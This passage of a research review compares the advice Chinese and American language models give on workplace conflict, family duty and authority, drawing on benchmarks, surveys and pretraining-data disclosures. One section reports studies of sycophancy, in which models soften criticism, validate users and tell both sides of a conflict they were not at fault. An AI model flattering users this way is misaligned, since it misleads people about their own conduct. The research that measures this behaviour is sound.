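The choice of method can create or hide a difference between developers. With native-language generation, Claude recommended confrontation about 10 points less often than the Qwen models, the largest gap between Qwen and any of the leading American chatbots in the test. With persona prompts, that gap almost disappeared, because the persona raised Claude's rate by 11 points but each Qwen model's by only about 1. Two of the Gemma models became slightly less confrontational with the persona.

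These averages combine Chinese with Spanish, Arabic and nine other languages, so Qwen might still behave differently from American models when someone writes in Chinese. They also cover only one Chinese company, and DeepSeek or Kimi might give different advice.

### English problems in Chinese translation

The questions came from people who chose to post on an English-language forum, and many of them had already decided to speak up. Someone who asks "How do I tell my teammate to stop" wants help with wording, while someone else with the same teammate might ask how to make him notice without saying anything. The first question is still about what to say after it is translated into Chinese.

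The translations also varied in quality. Won and Hu scored how close the back-translations were to the original, with 1 meaning identical in meaning. Spanish averaged 0.976 and Chinese 0.912. Only 178 of the 600 Chinese translations reached 0.95, the threshold for a stricter check. Among the translations that passed, personas and native-language generation still differed in the same direction in every language. This supports the finding about personas, but it doesn't test the comparison between East Asian languages and English.

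The selection method could miss differences in politeness. For a Korean question about asking one's parents to respect one's privacy, the program produced a version with the respectful word for parents and the humble word for "my". The method selected a version with the plain words because its back-translations were slightly closer to the original and more consistent. English has no such distinction, so the more respectful version could not score higher for its politeness. The models therefore received a less deferential question than many Koreans would have written. Chinese has fewer forms of this kind, but a translation could still lose the difference between the ordinary and polite words for "you".

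Won and Hu checked the judge, GPT-4o, by having Claude Sonnet 5 rescore three of the models' answers to 100 questions. The two judges agreed on the direction of 58 of 60 differences in style between personas and native-language generation. But both are American models and read the answers in English. The confrontation rates avoid this problem because they come from the models' own choices.

Won and Hu did not ask Chinese speakers what they would advise. A rate of 23 percent looks more "East Asian" than 34 percent only to someone who already believes that people in East Asia avoid confrontation. Won and Hu say their results describe the models and are not evidence about real language communities.

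### How frank the models are with the user

A model can advise a user to be frank with a friend while being very tactful with the user. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested how models treat the user, using 1,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was, so some criticism was due. GPT-4o then judged whether each model had softened its criticism or guidance, which the researchers call indirectness.

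Klem and Peters queried ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through each model's public website and its application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to the model. Most researchers use an API because it is faster and easier to control.

All four models were more indirect on their websites than through the API. The odds of a softened answer (softened answers divided by all others) were 1.26 times as high on the website for DeepSeek and 4.06 times as high for ChatGPT. If a model softened half of its answers through the API, an odds ratio of 1.26 would mean about 56 percent on the website, and a ratio of 4.06 about 80 percent.

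Klem and Peters also measured three other ways models protect the user's face: validating the user, accepting the user's account of the situation, and siding with whoever is asking. To measure the last, they described 1,000 other conflicts once from each side and counted how often a model told both people they were not at fault. The table gives the average rate across all four measures.

| Model | API | Website |
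|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |

DeepSeek, the Chinese model, protected the user's face more than any of the American models when tested through the API, but less than ChatGPT and Claude on the website. A researcher using the API and an ordinary user on the website could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether DeepSeek is unusually tactful. Won and Hu's rates for GPT and Claude also came from APIs, so they may not match what people see on the websites.

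DeepSeek's reversal came from its habit of siding with whoever asked. It told both people they had done nothing wrong in 82.3 percent of conflicts through the API, compared with 43.0 percent on the website. Klem and Peters suggest that the website's greater consistency may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That is hard to accept because the same Chinese company runs both versions, so its culture alone can't explain the 39-point gap. Clearing both people could just as easily be a way of keeping the peace. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't identify which feature of the websites caused the differences.

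The individual answers were also unstable. When Klem and Peters submitted the same post to a website three times, GPT-4o's verdict on indirectness stayed the same in only about two-thirds of cases. The posts were in English, so the study doesn't show how frank DeepSeek is with someone who writes in Chinese. Models from more than one country tend to side with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models, including ones from Qwen and DeepSeek, and found the tendency to be widespread.

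### Writing the difficult message

People also ask models to write awkward messages. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash draft emails that asked a supervisor for a favour, disagreed with them or refused a task. They counted indirect and softening language, such as hedges and apologies, per 100 words. All three models used much more of this language when prompted in Japanese than in English, and GPT-5.5 used the least in both languages.

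This matches the shift away from confrontation in East Asian languages, but it may only reflect the conventions of Japanese business email, where set polite phrases are standard. A model could use those phrases and still recommend that the employee refuse the task. The study tested no Chinese models or Chinese prompts.

The study also shows why a model's default style matters. Sakai and colleagues asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write emails in their own language, first alone and then with an AI draft available. In one scenario, the employee needs last-minute leave for a close friend's wedding. The more direct draft described missing the wedding as "truly not an option", while the more indirect one included several apologies and a humble request for permission.

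The participants' emails moved towards the style of whichever draft they received. The shift was largest when the draft clashed with their own culture's style, so Japanese participants changed most with direct drafts and Americans with indirect ones. The researchers chose drafts with a strong contrast, so everyday drafts probably have a smaller effect.

### Helping someone save face

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models help people in ten East and Southeast Asian countries, including China. It covers 42 types of situation, one of which is mediating conflicts and saving face. GPT-5 mini plays a user whose cultural constraints emerge gradually over several turns, and the tested model has to infer them. GPT-5 mini then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using a list of taboos and goals that the tested model never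 sees.

In one conversation, a woman on the Korean island of Jeju wants her mother-in-law to stop leaving outdoor shoes on the heated floor where the family sits. The assistant first suggests putting a basket for shoes by the door, so that nobody needs to criticise the mother-in-law. When the woman asks for something to say in private, it gives her one short, polite sentence. The assistant redirects first and then helps her confront mildly, so a forced choice between the two can't record its full advice.

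In another conversation, an Indonesian uncle on a small pension worries that his wedding gift will look too small. Among other ideas, the assistant suggests that a trusted relative could quietly add money so that the total looks larger. GPT-5 mini gave the conversation 1 out of 5 for harmlessness because it counted the suggestion as deception. The relative might consider it a kindness, so the score for this face-saving advice depends partly on the benchmark's distinction between tact and lying.

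Tan, Zheng and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the overall scores for some of the Chinese and American models, and the share of conversations in which the judge found no broken taboo or safety rule.

| Model | Developer's country | Average score | No violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | United States | 4.28 | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 4.11 | 91.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | China | 3.82 | 85.6% |
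| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 3.80 | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 3.74 | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 3.66 | 77.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 3.51 | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 3.40 | 80.1% |

The Chinese models' averages again fall within the range of the American models', with no sign of an advantage in Asia. But these averages cover food, funerals, money and health across ten countries, so they provide little evidence about face-saving or about China in particular. They also measure how well a model helped, not how direct it was by default, so a model could score well by being blunt with a user who wanted bluntness.

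GPT-5 mini came first in a test where it also played the user and the judge. About 90 percent of the scores it gave as judge were within one point of the average human score, based on ratings by 42 people from the relevant countries. The scores are therefore a reasonable rough guide, but this broad measure of agreement could miss a small preference for OpenAI's models.

### Choosing among the five conflict styles

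*Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) compares models' choices with people's, which Won and Hu did not do, though the people were Indonesian. It introduces 1,834 multiple-choice dilemmas based on Indonesian news stories. The four options usually represent different conflict styles, from a set of five that closely resembles Rahim's. "Collaborating", for example, means seeking a solution that suits both sides, like Rahim's integrating style. Five people from a group of 185 Indonesians answered each question.

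The researchers scored each model by the average share of respondents who chose the same option it did. GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max, scored between 50 and 52 percent, whether or not the prompt told them to answer as an Indonesian citizen. The Indonesians disagreed with one another so often that even a model always picking the most popular option would have scored only about 62 percent.

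Supryadi and colleagues found the models too collaborative when they wrote their own answers. Similarly, seven of the eight models in Won and Hu's test chose redirection more often than confrontation. A habit of seeking solutions that suit everyone would make Chinese and American models sound alike, even if they would disagree when forced to take a side. It could also frustrate users in either country, because some conflicts have no solution that both sides will accept.

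## Advice on family duty, personal choice and authority

When a family conflict leaves little room for compromise, a model's advice shows more clearly whether it puts personal choice or duty first. For example, an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home has to go or stay, and someone whose family has begun planning an arranged marriage has to accept or refuse the match.

In early 2026 the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata put ten such dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* All three models are American, so the study can't compare American and Chinese developers, but it shows what advice a user in China might get from an American model.

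### Ten dilemmas for users in ten countries

Each dilemma is a short first-person account that ends "What should I do?" One user is failing a degree that their parents took out loans to pay for. Another has severe anxiety, and the family says that seeing a therapist would bring shame on them. The third dilemma resembles the product launch meeting. The user is certain that a manager's decision is wrong and knows a better approach, but people in that workplace see open objections to a senior as disrespectful, and colleagues advise keeping quiet.

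Venkata used four versions of each prompt to separate the effect of the language from the effect of naming a country.

| Version | Language | User names a country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No |
| 2 | Local language | No |
| 3 | Local language | Yes, for example "I am from China" |
| 4 | English | Yes |

The first version served only as the American baseline. Versions 3 and 4 name the same country in different languages, so comparing them shows the effect of language. Comparing versions 2 and 3, which use the same language, shows the effect of naming the country.

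Two model judges, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Venkata averaged their ratings. The three models' answers averaged 3.95 when the questions were in Chinese and named no country. Naming China lowered the average to 3.50. The average was also 3.50 when the questions named China but were in English, although the change of language could still have moved individual models in opposite directions.

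To check whether the advice suited each country, Venkata matched each dilemma with a question from the World Values Survey and converted the country's average answer to a 1–5 scale. The gap is the judges' score minus this figure. In the article's example, a model scores 3.9 for its advice to an Indian woman whose husband expects her to give up her career. The survey figure for India is 2.08, so the gap is 3.9 − 2.08 = 1.82. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice is more individualist than the country's values.

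The average gap over all 840 answers was +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) had similar gaps, and Gemini's was smaller (+0.46). The table shows the gaps for six of the ten countries, calculated from the published scores, with slight mismatches due to rounding.

| Country | Average score of the advice | Average survey figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
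| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The gaps for Russia and China are both larger than India's, although the article singles out Nigeria and India as having the largest. Japan is the only country with a negative gap. Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, while the survey shows a fairly individualist society.

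### Why the gap is hard to interpret

The two numbers are hard to compare mainly because they measure different things. A judge's 3.9 rates how strongly one piece of advice favours the individual, while the survey figure shows where a country's answers fall on a rescaled question, so a 3 on one scale need not mean the same as a 3 on the other. Someone can tell a survey interviewer that family comes first and still advise a friend to leave a degree they are failing. It would be fairer to ask people in each country to write advice on the same dilemmas, then have the same judges score it. Even that would show what people usually advise, which may not be what a particular user wants. A test called PACT examines this conflict.

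Another problem is that most of the survey questions don't appear to be about the subjects in the dilemmas. The table compares the article's label for each question with the question that has the same number in the World Values Survey's master questionnaire.

| Label in the article | Question number | What the question asks | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 71 | Confidence in the government | Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor |
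| Gender roles | 75 | Confidence in universities | Wife's career |
| Divorce | 45 | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Obedience | 31 | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child abroad, reporting a relative |
| Religion | 6 | Importance of religion | Therapy, religious event |

The survey catalogue IHSN's variable list for the Chinese survey data also gives questions 71 and 75 as confidence in the government and in universities. The article's scores suggest that it used the wrong data, rather than just printing the wrong question numbers. Its gender-role scores make Germany (2.09) more traditional than Nigeria (2.40). That ranking would be surprising for attitudes to women's work, but much less so for trust in universities.

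The rescaling also seems to differ from the article's formula, which sets the lowest possible answer to 1 and the highest to 5. In the World Values Survey (2024) catalogue entry for the United States, the unweighted answers on confidence in the government average 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4. The formula gives 1 + 4 × (2.92 − 1) / 3 = 3.56, but the article lists 4.10.

The article lists China at exactly 1.00 on the same question. Under the stated formula, every Chinese respondent would have to choose "a great deal" of confidence. More likely, the calculation used the lowest and highest country averages as its endpoints, in which case 1.00 means only that China had the lowest average among the countries compared.

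Even the worked example is uncertain, because it uses India's average over all five questions (2.08), while the article's table gives 1.00 for the question assigned to that dilemma. Using 1.00 would make the gap 2.90 instead of 1.82.

These choices also help produce the Japanese result. Four of Japan's ten survey figures are 5.00, the top of the scale, so no advice on those four dilemmas could have a positive gap. Venkata checked the result by removing the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, which made the gap slightly more negative (−0.48), but two of the four dilemmas where Japan is at the maximum remained. The article also attributes Japan's high score partly to acceptance of divorce, although the World Values Survey (2023) catalogue entry for Japan labels the question "Greater respect for authority".

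The judges' own stereotypes could also contribute. Their instructions included the user's country but not the dilemma. A judge that stereotypes Japan as group-minded might score the same answer lower for a Japanese user than for an American one. The models' picture of Japan may be outdated, but this study doesn't establish that.

The average of +0.76 is therefore a poor measure of how far American models depart from local values. The advice scores are more useful on their own. They suggest that American models give users in China moderately individualist advice, and that the advice becomes less individualist when the user mentions being from China. Someone checking whether the advice about the eldest child suits Chinese values could start with question 38 in the same survey, which the article did not use. It asks whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

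### Challenging a manager

Venkata found one clear exception to the individualist pattern. The average gap on whether to challenge the manager was −0.26. Venkata interprets this to mean that the models were more deferential than people in the countries concerned, and suggests that the models learned caution from human resources guides and management forums.

That comparison has the same problem, because its survey figure appears to measure confidence in the government. Adding the survey figures back to the published gaps gives an approximate score for the advice itself.

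| Dilemma | Score of the advice | Survey figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife's career | 4.3 | 2.4 | +1.85 |
| Arranged marriage | 4.2 | 2.4 | +1.78 |
| Unhappy marriage | 3.9 | 2.4 | +1.44 |
| Religious event or career | 3.2 | 3.3 | −0.04 |
| Challenging the manager | 3.1 | 3.4 | −0.26 |

On the judges' scale, 3 means balanced, so the advice about the manager was on average neither individualist nor collectivist. It was still much less individualist than the advice about marriage, and that difference doesn't depend on the survey.

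The exception cannot apply to China, because China's survey figure for this dilemma is 1.00, the bottom of the scale, and advice to Chinese users could not score lower. If that advice scored close to the overall average of 3.1, the gap for China would be about +2.

The difference between the advice on work and on marriage may have little to do with respect for rank. The user says that open objections can seriously damage careers in that workplace, so advising some caution is sensible even for a model that doesn't generally favor deference to managers. The user can also compromise by raising the problem privately, while someone facing an arranged marriage has fewer such options.

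The scale from collectivist to individualist is also a poor measure of deference, because an employee may stay silent to protect a promotion or speak up to save the team from wasted work. Venkata had DeepSeek-V3 rate deference to authority separately, and the average was 3.15. But the instructions described the ends of the scale only as collectivist and individualist, so it's unclear whether a score above 3 means more deference or less.

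### Writing the local standard into the test

Researchers can write down what good advice should look like in each country instead of inferring it from a survey. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, has scoring rules for China that penalise answers that coach a child to defy or directly confront their parents. The rules favour ways of telling someone about a problem that protect everyone's face. An answer also loses marks if it names only parents as trusted adults, because grandparents often do much of the caring.

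These rules sometimes put the child before the parents. If a child describes depression or panic, the model should point them to a school counsellor or a hotline, because parents may mistake the symptoms for laziness. The model should also support a gay child but not advise them to come out or confront their parents, because the social consequences could be serious. Advice not to confront a parent can therefore come from concern for the child's safety as well as from filial piety.

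A written standard is easier to inspect than a rescaled survey average, but it depends on its writers' view of Chinese families. These rules are also for young children, who rely on their parents in ways that a 30-year-old with a job offer abroad does not. For adults, the CultureConverse benchmark by Tan and colleagues includes tasks on financial support for parents, living arrangements and careers that affect the family. It presents both these choices and the decision to defer to an institution or push back as a balance between personal goals and obligations.

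### DeepSeek on institutions and friends

Venkata's study used DeepSeek only as a judge, so no Chinese model gave advice. Kan, He and colleagues (2026) compared Western and Chinese models in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, and report that the Western ones put values such as autonomy first while the Chinese ones favoured harmony. But two models can rank those values differently and still give the employee the same advice, since most people who value harmony would also want the testing done.

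*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, by Nattavudh Powdthavee of Nanyang Technological University, used more specific situations and asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable someone's decision was. Fifteen of the situations in the first study involved institutions, and nine involved friends, relatives or colleagues. The second study reused these types of situation and printed the full texts.

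In one institutional dilemma, a worker discovers that an employer is hiding serious safety violations. Managers threaten to dismiss the worker for saying more, and the company controls the official complaint channels. The worker tells a journalist. In one interpersonal dilemma, a person learns that a close friend at the same organisation has made a significant error. The friend asks them to say nothing, and they stay silent even though the organisation's rules require them to report it.

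In the first study, DeepSeek was 0.48 points stricter in Mandarin than the four American models about institutional decisions, but more lenient about interpersonal ones. The gap on institutional decisions was about half as large in English.

The second study used new versions of the situations. Half of the institutional ones left it unclear whether the institution worked properly. In the safety case, for instance, some earlier reports had led to improvements and others had harmed the workers who made them. The table shows how the comparison changed, using the rank-biserial correlation. This is the share of random pairs in which the American model's rating is higher than DeepSeek's, minus the share in which it is lower. A positive number means DeepSeek was stricter, and 0 means no difference.

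| Comparison | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional, in Mandarin | 0.170 | 0.158 |
| Institutional, in English | 0.058 | 0.046 |
| Interpersonal, in Mandarin | −0.182 | −0.057 |

The institutional result in Mandarin held up well, but the interpersonal difference shrank by more than two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. DeepSeek's leniency towards friends may therefore have come from the particular situations or model versions in the first study.

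A model can judge these decisions strictly without deferring to authority. The institutional dilemmas include bribing officials, protesting against a policy, reporting an employer, hiring a relative and evading tax. Disapproval of the worker who talks to a journalist favours the employer, while disapproval of the manager who hires a relative places fair rules above family loyalty, but both lower the average.

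The article gives DeepSeek's results only for all five types together, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's lower average reflects mainly a tougher view of corruption or more respect for authority. If the five types are weighted equally, either could produce the 0.48-point gap in the first study. DeepSeek's average would fall by that much if it rated bribery, hiring relatives and tax evasion 0.8 points lower than the American models did and matched them on protest and on reporting an employer. It would fall by the same amount if DeepSeek rated only protest and reporting an employer lower, by 1.2 points each.

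### Explanations for DeepSeek's strictness

Powdthavee attributes the result to content moderation. DeepSeek differed most from the American models in Mandarin on questions about government, corruption or protest, topics that Chinese developers have political reasons to control. The explanation is plausible because China regulates what chatbots may tell the public. It also fits the smaller gap in English and the lack of a clear difference on friendship in the second study.

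But moderation should have a large effect on answers about a banned demonstration or an online post criticising the government, and little effect on answers about a school official who admits a friend's child. The pooled average can't show whether this prediction is right.

Refusals don't explain the gap either. DeepSeek declined some of the institutional questions in Mandarin, but so did GPT-4o. In the second study, only 27 of the 3,600 ratings of institutional situations in Chinese were missing across all six models. If moderation is responsible, it mostly changed DeepSeek's ratings instead of preventing it from answering.

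Ordinary disapproval of corruption could produce the same result. Chinese text might condemn corruption more strongly than English text does, or DeepSeek's post-training might have rewarded respect for the law. Neither explanation requires anyone to have suppressed a political opinion. DeepSeek was the only Chinese model in the study, so the strictness could also be specific to one company.

A simpler possible explanation for the first study's reversal is that DeepSeek distinguished less between the two kinds of dilemma. In Mandarin, its averages for the two kinds were only 0.24 points apart, compared with 1.05 for the American models. That would make it look strict on dilemmas that other models accept and lenient on those they reject. This explanation fits the second study less well, because there DeepSeek remained stricter about institutions without being clearly more lenient about friends.

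Results across the study's nine languages give little reason to think that models show greater loyalty to relatives in Chinese. In the second study's ambiguous version of hiring a relative, the six models' average ratings were nearly the same in every language, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points, compared with 0.34 for paying a traffic officer to avoid a charge. Ratings in Chinese were also very close to those in Danish. Powdthavee had expected these two languages to differ most because Denmark and China have such different institutions. He attributes the similarity to the American lean that Haslett and colleagues found in every model they tested.

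### Which country's rules the model assumes

Models may also give different advice because it is based on different countries' laws. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested this with 60 short prompts about public rules and services that named no country, such as "Employment contract rules and termination protections". Each prompt was given in English and Chinese to four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers used.

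With no further instructions, many answers compared several countries or stayed general. Instructions to be helpful and concise changed little. In a third condition, the researchers told the models to give only one answer. The table shows the assumptions in those answers.

| Models and language | American rules | Chinese rules | Another country's | No single country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models, English | 69.6% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 8.3% |
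| Chinese models, English | 81.1% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| American models, Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 40.4% |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% | 1.1% | 47.2% |

Overall, 74.5 percent of the English answers used American rules and 53.3 percent of the Chinese answers used Chinese rules. Which country's rules an answer used depended much more on the language than on the model's developer. In English, the Chinese models used American rules more often than the American models did. In all three conditions, changing the language shifted all seven models in the same direction.

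Developer origin made more difference when the models had no added instruction and were free to stay general. In that condition, the Chinese models assumed Chinese rules in 61.7 percent of their Chinese answers, compared with 42.9 percent for the American models. But the Chinese models differed widely among themselves. Across all three conditions, Qwen3.5-9B assumed Chinese rules in 68 percent of its Chinese answers and Qwen3-8B in 38 percent.

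The prompts may exaggerate how much the models infer from the Chinese language alone. They use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the script is also a clue to the user's location. The prompts also state only a topic, whereas a real user might mention a city or an employer. Wang and Suresh say that their design can't separate the effects of training text, human feedback, translation and the companies' hidden instructions. Their annotations are fairly reliable, since a second annotator agreed on 125 of the 150 answers checked.

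An assumption about the law can easily be mistaken for a cultural value. Suppose the junior employee asks whether it is safe to correct the manager in the meeting. Employers in most of the United States can dismiss someone without giving a reason, while employers in China need one of the grounds listed in law. If a model's answers assume American law in English and Chinese law in Chinese, the English answer may urge more caution. A researcher could then conclude that the model is more deferential to hierarchy in English, even though only the legal assumption differs.

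Chinese law obliges adult children to support parents who need help. In the dilemma about the eldest child, a model that gives this duty extra weight when answering in Chinese would look more collectivist, but its advice might only reflect the user's legal position. Similarly, when the American and Chinese models that Negru and colleagues tested disagreed about banning unpaid internships, their answers may have been based on different labour markets.

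The same problem affects the comparison of DeepSeek with American models. If DeepSeek more often treats a banned demonstration described in Mandarin as taking place in China, it may rate the decision to go ahead as less acceptable because it predicts harsher consequences. That rating would reflect a judgement about risk and could occur without content moderation or respect for the government.

Wang and Suresh asked about rules, not personal dilemmas, so they don't show how often this happens when people ask for advice. Venkata's scores for China suggest that in personal dilemmas, models treat the prompt's language as only a partial clue to the user's country. Adding "I am from China" to a Chinese prompt lowered the individualism score by 0.45, but it should have changed little if the models had already assumed that the user was from China. Researchers can remove much of the ambiguity by naming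 the country in every prompt and, where the law matters, stating the relevant rule. Any remaining difference between the models would be better evidence of a difference in values.

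## What the pretraining data contributes

Two models might give the junior employee different advice even when the prompt names the country and the relevant law. One possible reason is the text they learned from. People write about difficult bosses in advice forums, management guides and novels, and the usual way of dealing with such a boss in these texts may differ from one language to another.

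### From forum posts to a default

A model can learn during pretraining to recommend disagreeing with a superior in private, even from text that never mentions harmony or face. Suppose 1,000 posts on a Chinese forum describe a manager's mistake in a meeting, and the top reply to 600 of them recommends raising it privately. Training on these posts makes the model more likely to follow a description of a similar problem with phrases like "after the meeting". The model can learn the same association from a management guide, where a heading about disagreeing with a superior is followed by steps that include speaking privately, or from novels in which characters who contradict the boss in public usually lose their jobs.

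*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) proposed a simple version of this mechanism: models pick up values from the words that occur together in each language. The researchers turned survey questions into prompts for three small multilingual models in 13 languages. The models' answers matched people's values poorly, and *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) found the same for the models it tested. The mechanism is plausible, but these early tests did not show that it gives models a national culture.

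Most large models are trained on more than one language, so the result also depends on how separately they learn each language. Suppose 30 percent of replies in English text and 60 percent in Chinese text recommend speaking to someone privately. A model that learned the two languages separately would recommend it at those rates in each. A model that pooled all its training text, 80 percent of it English, would recommend it at a rate of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 percent in both languages. If only 13 percent of the text were English, the pooled rate would be about 56 percent.

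### What developers disclose about their text

Chinese developers have used both mixes. *WeLM* (2022) describes a Chinese model trained on 87 percent Chinese and 13 percent English text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes research models from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu, trained on four English tokens (words or pieces of words) for every Chinese one. A review by GovAI, a research institute, found that many of the 26 early models it covered were trained only on Chinese data.

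The developers of today's best-known Chinese models publish much less about their pretraining data. The table draws on the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and, for Kimi K2, the news article *Born To Be Agentic*. The Llama figures come from *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025).

| Model | Developer's country | Tokens | Languages |
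|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 14.8 trillion | Mostly English and Chinese, split not given |
| Qwen3 | China | 36 trillion | 119 languages and dialects, shares not given |
| Kimi K2 | China | 15.5 trillion | Datasets undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4 | China | More than 32 trillion | More multilingual text than V3, shares not given |
| Llama 3.1 | United States | About 15 trillion | Emphasis on eight languages, Chinese not among them |

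The description of DeepSeek-V3's corpus is so vague that the corpus could contain four times as much English as Chinese, or the reverse. DeepSeek expanded its multilingual text for V4 to capture more rare knowledge "across different cultures", but reproducing facts about a culture's festivals is different from giving the advice its members would give. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a later report from the same company, is no more specific about languages.

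The American model Llama 3 was trained on more than 90 percent English text, according to *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025). Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows the exact makeup of ChatGPT's and Claude's training data.

Developers could publish these numbers. For example, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, gives the planned share of each language at every stage of pretraining. English rises from 73 percent in the first stage to 90 percent in the last, while Chinese falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. A model from an East Asian company can therefore still learn mostly from English.

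Without such figures, outsiders have to guess from performance. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) tested models on questions in 11 languages and varied the language they reasoned in. Qwen3-32B averaged 86.4 percent when it reasoned in Chinese and 87.7 percent when it reasoned in English. The researchers argue that a model reasons best in languages that are common in its pretraining text, which would mean Qwen's contained a lot of both. But Alibaba could also have produced this result by training Qwen to reason in Chinese after pretraining.

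Even if developers published each language's share of the pretraining data, that wouldn't show how much of the text in each language gives advice, which is the most useful number. A corpus could be half Chinese and still contain few conversations about bosses or parents. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes the complaint that some of the Chinese text easily available online reflects official, sanctioned language. A model that learned Chinese mainly from such text would have had few examples of how colleagues settle a quarrel.

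### Why Chinese models might answer like Americans

Haslett and colleagues found Chinese models closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones. The obvious explanation is that these models are trained on a great deal of English text. The consultancy Sinolytics, in Table.Media's *AI* (2024), put English at 43.2 percent of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and Chinese at 5.2 percent. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025) reports that Chinese training datasets still lag behind English ones in both size and quality.

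English text can also improve a model's Chinese. WeLM's developers trained versions of their model with different shares of English. On a set of Chinese language tests, the version with 13 percent English beat the one with 1 percent, even though it was trained on less Chinese. The developers suggest this is because English words often appear in the Chinese tests. Even a company that cared only about Chinese users would have a reason to include some English.

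English can dominate the training data even when the aim is to improve a model's Chinese. *Towards Effective and Efficient Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2024) describes further training of Llama 3 to strengthen its Chinese and its scientific reasoning. The last stage used seven parts English to one part Chinese and two parts synthetic (model-written) text. Chinese developers' use of English text, sometimes in large amounts, is therefore well documented, but any figure for its share in the training data of DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi is a guess.

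Shared web sources are a related explanation. In the Tsinghua and Zhipu research models, 80.2 percent of the English text came from Common Crawl, and the developers processed it in much the same way as RedPajama, an open copy of the data behind Meta's first Llama model. The training data for these models therefore overlaps with American training data. The same is probably true of the commercial Chinese models, but their developers don't list their sources.

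Tests of language ability are consistent with this explanation but add little support. *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* (2024) tested six open Chinese models on 18 languages and could not distinguish their performance from that of international models. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between Chinese and Western models' scores across languages, with the Chinese models clearly better only at Mandarin. But almost any two models will do better in French than in Uyghur because the web has more French, so their scores would correlate even if their training data had no pages in common. Similar language ability also doesn't mean that models give similar advice.

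The explanation with the least evidence is that Chinese models learned American habits from text written by American models. Chinese developers do use synthetic text. Alibaba had its own Qwen2.5 models write trillions of tokens for Qwen3, including textbooks, instructions, and questions with answers. Moonshot had a model rephrase factual texts in different styles for Kimi K2. If Qwen2.5 already gave American-sounding advice, its textbooks could pass that habit on to Qwen3, but this wouldn't explain where Qwen2.5 got it.

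Chinese developers have had access to text from ChatGPT. OpenCSG's researchers mention a dataset of Chinese and English conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba used it in pretraining. A developer might also collect ChatGPT's answers by accident, because people paste them into forums and blogs. DeepSeek removes batches of automatically generated pages from its web data, but such a filter could easily miss a single reply copied from a chatbot.

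Synthetic text can make up a large part of American models' training data too. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix for an American model, for which a contractor generated more than 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text. If developers everywhere train on one another's outputs, models could grow more alike without becoming more American.

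### Whether a Chinese question draws on English concepts

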